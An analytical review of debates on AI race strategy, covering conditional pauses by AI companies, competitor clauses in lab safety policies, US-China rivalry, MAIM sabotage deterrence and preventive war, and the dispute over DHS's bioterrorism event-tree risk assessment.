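Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends conditional pauses, in which a company stops first and resumes if the others don't join it. The company would halt its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments aimed at making AI more capable. Its researchers would move to safety work or products instead of losing their jobs. It would define the pause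 to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition with competitors. It could then adjust the definition as others joined.

A temporary stop limits the damage if the competitor doesn't stop too. In the example above, the careful company could stop for three months. If its competitor keeps going, the company resumes, reaches the dangerous level in month 15 and still has a three-month lead. If the competitor also stops for those three months, the lead stays at six months and everyone gains three months to prepare.

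Irving hopes that a company which sees a competitor stop will stop too. But a competitor that refuses gets three months of progress while the leader is stopped, and then the race resumes. The threat to resume will only persuade a competitor that would rather have a lasting shared pause than those three months. With a shorter deadline, a competitor gains less by refusing, but directors, investors and perhaps a government have less time to agree to join.

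Irving warns that conditional pauses, in which a company promises to stop if others do too, are harder to get than they look. Such a promise obliges executives to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing and why, which he thinks companies seldom do. A company willing to stop outright might therefore refuse a conditional pause, although critics often assume it would agree because the conditional promise commits it to less.

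Suppose that when the three months end, one competitor has stopped training its largest model but is still training smaller ones, another says it will stop when its current run is finished, and a third has said nothing. The executives have to decide whether this counts as joining, while investors urge them to say that it doesn't. OpenAI's September pause fits Irving's view of how companies behave, because a model had reached the internet when it should not have, and the company could act on that without guessing at anybody's intentions.

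The law may be another obstacle. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, which is a problem for Alexander's joint pause. A company that stops alone seems to face less legal risk, but a public offer to stop if rivals do can also attract the authorities. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a US printer of newspaper coupons, told analysts that it would stop fighting its only major competitor for customers, but would return to its old low prices if the competitor did not hold back too. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. That offer was about prices, and officials might well be more lenient about safety, but a cautious company would still have a lawyer review a conditional pause before announcing it.

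### Pauses in nuclear testing

Governments tried conditional pauses several times during the Cold War. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, said it would stop but might resume if other countries kept testing. The United States and Britain tested that summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. In August, President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviets also stopped. After a few more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries paused for almost three years.

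The Soviet Union ended that pause in September 1961 with a large series of tests that must have taken months to prepare. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests again and invited the United States to join him. He extended the pause several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

A rival joined one of these three pauses and ignored the other two. Three cases are far too few to give a probability for AI, but they show that both reactions happen, even between the same two countries. They also show a weakness in letting the side that pauses choose its own terms. The Soviet Union made its March 1958 offer when it had little to lose by stopping, which made Western governments suspicious. A company that announces a pause the week after it finishes training its best model should expect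 the same suspicion.

Nuclear testing was easier to pause than AI development. Other countries could detect all but the smallest explosions from far away, and a few months without tests barely weakened anyone's ability to deter an attack. But an AI company can train a model in an ordinary-looking data centre, and may believe a few months will decide who wins.

### Could one country go first?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) applies the conditional approach to a whole country. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to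 stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

This plan relies on China responding when the United States stops its own AI companies. American officials could say that they fear an AI catastrophe while hoping that China slows down alone, so their statements are weak evidence of what they believe. Stopping their own companies would be much stronger evidence, because it would require a sacrifice. But Lifland does not show that Chinese leaders would see it that way. They might decide that the Americans had run into technical trouble, or that a new president would reverse the policy.

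In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes American laws instead, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, a domestic speed limit would use up the lead before the safety work was finished, so some agreement with China is unavoidable. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, as Amodei seems to believe, the United States might be able to do it alone.

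Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. That would make an agreement easier to keep, but it does not settle whether either country should stop before the other does, and each may still want to see the other go first.

### Objections to Alexander

Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, accepts what he considers Alexander's best point: a global pause would be ideal but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in preparing for a world without one. But he thinks the two aims conflict less than Alexander does. Extreme versions of SURA could harm the fallback plan, but he expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable ones would help it on balance. He also argues that pushing AI forward uses up time everyone needs, and that people who resign from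 AI companies with a public warning do get attention.

Alexander and Mowshowitz are partly thinking about different people's reactions. Alexander worries that when a company stops, its competitors may take its customers. But voters and officials may also conclude that the danger is real, which could lead to laws that bind the competitors too. A stop that looks useless or harmful after three months could look wise if it led to a law a year later. The record so far only modestly supports this hope. After a summer of incidents and a public appeal by more than a thousand employees, the White House produced an Accord with audits but no limit on speed.

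In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more worried about how the fallback plan looks from outside. He says that in practice it amounts to ordinary racing. Each company decides that AI is dangerous and that it is one of the good ones, so it speeds up to beat the bad ones. He appeals to a principle Alexander defended years ago, that people should use methods that would make the world better if everyone used them. Racing because you think you are the good side fails that test, since every side can give the same reason.

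Buterin fears that others will react by imitating. He claims only medium confidence, and he relies mostly on moral argument and the example of the block size war, a dispute within the Bitcoin community in which both sides believed they were right. The history of AI companies is more direct evidence. The founders of OpenAI were worried about Google's dominance of AI in 2015, and people who left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and direction founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk presented xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative to Google and OpenAI. Each group had reasons to think it would be more careful, and together they turned a race with few competitors into a crowded one.

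Alexander replied that he favours every attempt at a fair bargain but does not think one side should surrender when bargaining fails. He compared SURA to asking Ukraine's soldiers to desert because war is evil, or to asking a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answered with other analogies. In one, a militia prepares to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. He asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the militia or arrest it too.

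In Alexander's analogy, the main danger is that the wrong side wins, while in Pace's, the careful side's project is itself a danger to everybody. A careful developer that stops removes some of the risk if most of it comes from losing control of whatever gets built, just as one lab's restraint lowers the total risk in Gan's model. Stopping could raise the risk if most of it comes from a reckless company or a dictatorship finishing first.

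The other difference is that the Mexican government in Pace's example has the power to arrest both groups, while Ukraine has no such authority to appeal to. Condemning every racing company makes more sense when a government is able and willing to stop them all, and Alexander's position is strongest when no government is. The United States government could stop the AI companies within its borders but has chosen not to. No authority has power over both the United States and China, so arguments that work for a company may fail for a country.

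### Promises that depend on competitors

Several AI companies have already written rivals' behaviour into their published safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a poorly protected AI system. Besides meeting the limit on added risk, OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

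Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has come to depend more on what others do. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It mentioned loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

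In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to hold back regardless of what competitors did. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned, much like Alexander, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It would still consider delaying development if it was in the lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

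Google DeepMind's 2025 framework goes further in one respect by making Google's adoption of the rules depend partly on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

Clauses like these could deter a competitor from skipping safety work, because the advantage it gains would shrink if the others dropped their safeguards too. But the deterrent is weak. The others need time to discover what happened, and the clauses allow them to respond without requiring it. Even if they do respond, the reckless company loses only some of its head start.

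These clauses are more effective as excuses for weakening safeguards. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals keep their safeguards at level 10, and one rival drops to level 4. OpenAI's clause requires it to remain safer than that rival, so it could drop only to about 5. The rival could not use the same wording to go lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. The decline therefore stops near the level of the first company to drop. Anthropic's 2024 wording set no such limit. Under either wording, one careless competitor can weaken the protection that several careful companies provide.

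The three versions of Anthropic's policy suggest that excusing has been the stronger effect, at least at that company. But Anthropic still takes some steps alone. It let in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei reports that they have started work. He also believes that companies copy each other's good safety practices because they compete for the same recruits. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is an executive's account of his own strategy. It is plausible for the use of outside evaluators, which slows a company down very little, but much less plausible for a pause, which might make a company lose its lead.

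OpenAI also promised, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI decides which project qualifies and when, so the promise has the difficulty that Irving describes. An executive would have to recognise the moment from ambiguous evidence and then give up the company's main business.

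Promises to stop if others do can also fail without anybody breaking them. If six companies each promise to stop once the other five have stopped, all six can keep racing forever. Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was to take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. A government could join early without having to act before the others were bound. AI companies could sign a pause that begins on the same day for all of them once, say, four of the six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed. That would bring Alexander's joint pause closer to Irving's conditional one, and no company would have to stop first.

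## How do rivals react when one side speeds up?

Some plans in the debate over stopping AI development depend on keeping a lead. Scott Alexander wants careful companies to stay ahead until AI is almost dangerous, and Dario Amodei wants to preserve America's advantage over China. Both have thought hard about what rivals would do if the leader stopped, but rivals also notice when the leader speeds up.

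Suppose the country in the licensing example pays its developers to go faster instead. This raises the domestic risk from 8 points to 9. But officials expect the lead to let them stop the rival before it builds its most dangerous systems, which would cut the risk from the rival from 4 points to 2. The total would then be 11, slightly lower than the 12 points with no policy. If the rival matches the pace by dropping its safety tests, the risk from it might rise to 7 and the total to 16. If the rival decides it can't win and both countries agree to slow down, the total might fall to 7. If it attacks, the result is a war, which the officials left out of their comparison.

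### Matching, stealing and bargaining

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and opened their own chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a manager in charge of AI governance had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. This is only one product at one company, but Google seems to have matched its rival's pace and cut safety work at the same time.

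A rival that is already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is in this position. They see little public sign that Chinese leaders are racing to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Most of the talk of a race comes from the United States, some of it from companies that would benefit from one. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secretive government, but if Rendall and colleagues are right, an American sprint to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

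Rivals can also steal the leader's work. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, fears a similar theft from AI companies. In July 2026 a security start-up broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and a government's hackers could presumably do more. If China stole an AI that could do research better than people, American companies would lose their lead just when they had planned to use it for safety work.

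Competition sometimes leads to a bargain. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved a missile defence system, which the Nixon administration defended partly as something to trade away, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting such defences. But the competition also produced thousands of extra warheads, because the United States had already responded to Soviet missile defences by developing missiles that carried several warheads each, and the Soviet Union then built its own.

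### How a lead could start a war

States have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the other side's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself faster and faster.

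*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report in which Jacob Stokes, a national security adviser in the Obama years, urges the US to prepare for China's AI progress with measures including strikes on data centres. A Chinese official who read the report could conclude that China should prepare too.

Nuclear weapons have discouraged attacks because the victim could strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

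(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the upfront cost. If D is 100 and I is 5, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth more than 110. With a 10 per cent chance, the prize has to be worth more than 950.

In the paper's model of the AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't strike back. If the winner fails to control its AI, the resulting disaster ruins both sides. A government that holds back can therefore suffer the disaster anyway, so fear of it does less to restrain the race.

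This conclusion holds only if the winner dominates completely. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, the loser can still retaliate and ordinary deterrence survives. But in a crisis, a government that wrongly believed its weapons were vulnerable might use them first.

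### Can a lead buy time for safety?

The strongest case for accelerating despite these dangers is that a large lead could make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States could use part of that lead to spend extra time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. He also argued that the country could use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

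Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, and would then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation that America could withstand. It also assumes that the US government would use its lead time for safety work. They see little sign of that from the Trump administration, which talks about global dominance in AI. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September shows that a company will sometimes give up a little time, but Aschenbrenner's plan needs months.

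The more useful a lead is for safety, the stronger a rival's reasons to steal the technology or attack. A three-week lead leaves time for almost no safety work. Two years might leave time for a great deal, but the rival would also have two years in which to fear conquest and try to prevent it.

Abiri doubts that speed would produce a lasting lead. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that governments should give up safety rules to win the race. This belief assumes that a burst of speed creates a durable lead, that the rules slow developers substantially, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If clear rules attract investment, as he claims, removing them gains little speed. Without rules, he expects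 more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Each country that drops its rules to keep up adds to these shared dangers.

The shrinking gap is good evidence about how fast ordinary progress spreads. It is weaker evidence about a period when AI does most AI research, because a company that reached that point a few months early might quickly extend its lead. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on something like that happening, and so does the fear that would drive a rival to attack. If Abiri is right that leads disappear within months, a race offers less time for safety but also gives rivals less reason to go to war.

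### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that any great power would try to stop a rival from becoming unbeatable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose turning the temptation to attack into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would make clear that it will disrupt any project that looks like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. Powers would then have little reason to start such a project, because they would expect it to fail.

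The disruption would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on a rival, then covertly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres away from cities and eventually allow inspections.

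MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would sabotage a dangerous project to stop it, whereas a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to punish it afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

If mutual deterrence works, it could slow everyone down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that each side in a race tries to slow the other, but that under mutual deterrence each side also slows its own work.

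### Would the threats work?

States can deter only the projects they can see. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept inspections. That is fair, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide before the inspections exist. Preventing theft also conflicts with MAIM, because the better a company protects its work from spies, as Harjas recommends, the less its rivals can see of it.

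The threats also have to change the rival's decision. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses its programme whether it stops work or rivals sabotage it. Suppose success is worth 100 and there is an 80 per cent chance that rivals will sabotage the programme. Continuing has an expected value of 20, while stopping is worth zero. The threat works only if failure brings a further loss of more than 25, because an 80 per cent chance of losing 25 cancels out the expected gain of 20.

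Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps developing AI despite the threat of sabotage. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest methods. But protection could make MAIM less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become resistant to hackers and covert sabotage, missiles are the only threat left.

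Sabotage has had mixed results against nuclear programmes. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret and with more determination, according to a 2011 study by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is easier to sabotage because it needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground.

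Rivals also need to know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without people. David Abecassis, a critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a recursion could finish within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years, and that vague limits can also deter. For example, American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

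A company can approach full automation gradually. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a country could advance in steps so small that no single step seems to justify an attack.

Delaney also attaches probabilities to the proposal. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. He multiplies these and presents the result, about 25 per cent, as the chance that such pressure slows AI by at least six months. But he counts sabotage only if it causes a delay of that length, so his figures imply a 42 per cent chance of the delay. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17 per cent, China sabotages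 American AI and the United States does not back down.

These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and they depend on each other. Chinese leaders are less likely to attack if they expect the United States to escalate, and American leaders may not race openly if they expect sabotage.

### Reassurance and resilience

A leader can also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways for the United States to do this, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Delaney doubts that any promise could bind a country that had become too powerful for others to punish.

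Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, which makes an attack less rewarding. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would also have less reason to attack to prevent it. But MAIM's supporters want to avoid one form of resilience, hardened data centres, because a rival could see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

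Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, even without an agreement. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A rival that adopts a shared safety method becomes less dangerous without becoming weaker, so it has little reason to refuse.

### Iraq and the cost of a false alarm

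A government that sabotages a foreign AI project has to act on an estimate of its rival's capabilities and intentions. The 2003 invasion of Iraq began with such an estimate, and Stern and Wiener treat the invasion as an extreme use of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious danger. They also distinguish pre-emptive war, against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive war, against one that might happen later. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption, but sabotaging a project months before it could threaten anyone is closer to prevention.

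Stern and Wiener accept that a small probability can justify drastic action. A 1 per cent chance per year of an attack that would kill 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. With superintelligence, a country might fear losing everything, so the same arithmetic could make almost any suspicion seem enough to justify drastic action. But the risks of acting, which include nuclear war, are also enormous.

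Governments seriously underestimated the costs of invading Iraq. The Bush administration appeared to expect the war to cost less than $100 billion. In 2002 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that it would cost between $99 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, and direct spending had passed $150 billion by June 2005. The main benefit was supposed to be removing weapons of mass destruction, which Iraq turned out not to have. Stern and Wiener concede that the invasion might have been reasonable given what officials knew at the time, but they doubt that anybody weighed the consequences carefully. A formal comparison might not have prevented the war, since one by Steven Davis and colleagues found that the war would bring large net benefits.

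The false alarm was partly a reaction to earlier mistakes. Stern and Wiener cite eleven cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a weapons programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. After those failures and September 11, analysts were determined not to miss another threat. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, added that analysts are blamed for underestimating a danger but seldom for exaggerating one. An agency that had just missed a rival's AI breakthrough would be under the same pressure.

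Saddam Hussein's behaviour made American estimates of Iraq's arsenal less accurate. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had left doubts about his weapons partly to deter Iran, so American officials were misreading a bluff aimed at another country. AI companies that promise superintelligence to attract investors could mislead foreign governments in a similar way.

The Bush administration insisted that Iraq prove it had no weapons of mass destruction. That was almost impossible, because an admission would have suggested that there was more to find, and a denial looked like obstruction. When UN inspectors returned in 2002 and found nothing, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. A country accused of running a secret AI project would face the same difficulty, since it could open every data centre it admits to having and still be suspected of hiding another. Inspections can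 prevent a war over AI only if the accusing government decides beforehand what result would change its mind.

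## What happened when analysts gave terrorists fixed probabilities?

After September 11, American officials had to decide which of many possible attacks at home to prepare for, and for biological weapons they tried to calculate the answer. In April 2004 a presidential directive required the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, as a guide to spending on research and preparedness. DHS finished its first assessment in 2006, using a method that engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. That choice started a long argument about whether such a method can work for terrorists, who react to defenses.

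### Event trees and the risk formula

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that the assessment covered 28 biological agents, of which 27 were natural pathogens and one was anthrax engineered to resist several drugs. Dozens of biological weapons experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose each target and pathogen, acquire the pathogen, and so on. Computer models then estimated the harm.

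The assessment arranged these steps in an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go differently. In a tree for a reactor, for example, a pump works or fails, and then its backup works or fails. If the pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year and the backup then fails one time in 20, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 per cent. Some branches in the 2006 tree were terrorists' decisions, and the experts gave them probabilities in the same way.

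Many American security agencies summarise this kind of calculation in a formula:

risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequence

They call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that terrorists try to poison a city's water, an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would kill 5,000 people. The risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 5,000, or 10 expected deaths a year. A new filter that halves the chance of success seems to save five lives a year.

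That figure assumes the 2 per cent stays the same. If terrorists hear about the filter and give up, it saves all 10. If they attack the underground railway instead, it could save fewer than five, or none. Some attackers may have made a similar switch, to kidnapping, after airports installed metal detectors.

### The National Research Council's objections

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised the assessment's mathematics, its needless complexity and, more fundamentally, the way it modelled terrorists. The chapter on remedies, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

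The committee's main complaint was that the tree treated terrorists' deliberate choices as random events. In a draft that DHS (2008) quoted in its rebuttal, the committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Terrorists can get three pathogens, X, Y and Z, which would kill 100,000, 60,000 and 20,000 people. Experts put the chances that they choose each one at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so an attack would kill 72,000 people on average. A vaccine then cuts the toll from X to 10,000. If the probabilities stay the same, the average falls to 27,000. But terrorists who know about the vaccine and want to kill as many people as possible will switch to Y and kill 60,000.

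The fixed probabilities also make a second vaccine look less useful than it is. If it cut Y's death toll to 10,000, it would save 15,000 lives under the experts' probabilities. Against terrorists who always choose the deadliest option left, it would save 40,000, because they would switch to Z.

Committee chairman Parnell and four other members made the same complaint with an analogy to September 11. They argue that before the attacks, experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and airliners as its weapon. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

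This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a low estimate isn't necessarily wrong just because the event happened. A better argument is that al-Qaeda's choices depended on each other. Once it had decided to destroy skyscrapers, airliners became a much more likely weapon. An event tree can allow for that if experts estimate each choice given the earlier ones, but it can't easily allow for a terrorist who looks ahead to the number of deaths and works backwards to choose each step. The committee found that the 2006 probabilities took no account of the consequences of an attack.

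The committee proposed three kinds of model that would calculate the terrorists' choices instead of relying on experts' estimates. The simplest keeps the tree but replaces each probability for a terrorist's decision with a rule that the terrorist takes the most damaging branch. Another uses game theory. In the third, the government first buys a set of defences it can afford, such as 100 million doses of an anthrax vaccine. The attackers, who would almost certainly notice such a large purchase, then choose the attack that will now do the most damage, and the government responds with what it has bought. A computer searches for the purchases that minimise the final damage. The committee also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists, because they may think of attacks that the modellers missed.

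It also objected to DHS presenting each pathogen's risk as a share of the total. Suppose anthrax accounts for 50 points out of 100 and another pathogen for 20. If a vaccine halves the anthrax risk, the total falls to 75 and the other pathogen's share rises from 20 to 27 per cent, although it is no more dangerous than before. Its share would also rise if terrorists switched to it, so an official who saw only the shares could not tell the two cases apart. DHS replied that senior officials wanted relative risks and that its analysts could easily remove the scaling.

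### How the department defended itself

DHS rejected the claim that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. Its experts had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions before estimating probabilities, and DHS recalled that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed in a meeting that an expert could take all this into account in a single number. That is plausible for the defences in place when the estimate is made. But a government choosing between vaccines needs to know what the expert thinks terrorists would do after the next vaccine is introduced, and it can't learn that from the number.

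DHS was more persuasive when it criticized the alternatives. Two of the committee's models assume that terrorists know which choices will kill the most people. A biological attack has many steps that are hard to get right, and DHS pointed out that even the US government, after years of work on computer models, could not always predict the toll. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe an attack would do, and nobody had any.

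The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an example that supports DHS on this point. The cult sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a strain made for animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. A group this badly informed might well choose Z in the example above.

The committee answered that if terrorists pursue some other aim while the government tries to minimise deaths, fewer people die than the model predicts. That is true of the death toll, but a government with a limited budget could still spend it on a vaccine against Y when the real danger was Z.

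DHS had also ranked the pathogens by a simpler method, scoring them on several criteria, and this confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the tree's priorities. The agreement is some evidence that the arithmetic was sound, but much weaker evidence that either ranking predicts what terrorists will do.

Some of the dispute had little to do with terrorists. DHS admitted to only one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results, and accused the committee of reviewing the wrong disease model. It also asked why the committee, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in a 2007 interim report, now wanted to discard it. DHS was more conciliatory in public, promising in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and well supported.

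### Can experts simply estimate again?

In 2010 the argument moved to the journal Risk Analysis, where Barry Ezell, Steve Bennett, Detlof von Winterfeldt and two colleagues defended the use of event trees for terrorism. Gerald Brown wrote a reply with the risk analyst Tony Cox. Neither side was neutral, since Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, Ezell and von Winterfeldt had polled other experts for the department's rebuttal, and Brown had served on the National Research Council's committee.

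Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability is conditional on what the analysts know. The first estimates describe the world with its present defences. If the government is considering a new measure, experts can reassess all the probabilities as if it were in place, including the chance that terrorists choose each kind of attack. The difference in total risk between the two sets of estimates is the measure's benefit.

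In the example with three pathogens, experts who expected some terrorists to learn of the vaccine might change their probabilities from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 10, 60 and 30. The average toll would then be 43,000, well above the 27,000 from the old probabilities but below the 60,000 for terrorists who know everything. This estimate is sensible and addresses DHS's worry about all-knowing attackers better than the committee's simplest model does. But the probabilities are no longer fixed, because the experts have estimated them separately for each policy, with the terrorists' reaction included.

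This was hard to do with the model DHS had. The tree had more than a dozen stages, and the experts had given a range of possible values for each probability instead of a single figure. The National Academies judged that adapting the model for quick tests of new assumptions would be extremely difficult. Ten possible measures can be combined in 1,024 ways, and no panel of experts could reassess the whole tree 1,024 times. If they reassess only a few combinations, the model still uses the old probabilities for the rest.

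### Rankings that change what terrorists do

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) rejected a more basic claim by Ezell and colleagues, that conditional probabilities for terrorists are fundamentally no different from those for natural hazards and machines. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, might read a risk assessment, and their actions would then depend on how they used the information.

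Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. A group that sees the ranking chooses the third, because the government will be ready for the top two and the bottom two probably wouldn't work. The ranking is now wrong because the group saw it, and the attacks that the experts thought most likely have no chance of happening.

Another group has no idea which attacks would work, so it trusts the government's experts and attempts the one they rank as most likely to succeed. This time the ranking is self-fulfilling, and it would be even if the experts had drawn it up at random. Its accuracy would therefore be no evidence that they knew anything about terrorism.

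Both stories require a leak or a publication, and the 2006 assessment was originally secret. Information about AI is often easier to find. If a developer publishes tests showing that its model is good at one kind of cyberattack and poor at another, a criminal can use the results too. Publication may also help the defender. Brown and Cox think credible information about countermeasures could persuade attackers that a plan isn't worth trying.

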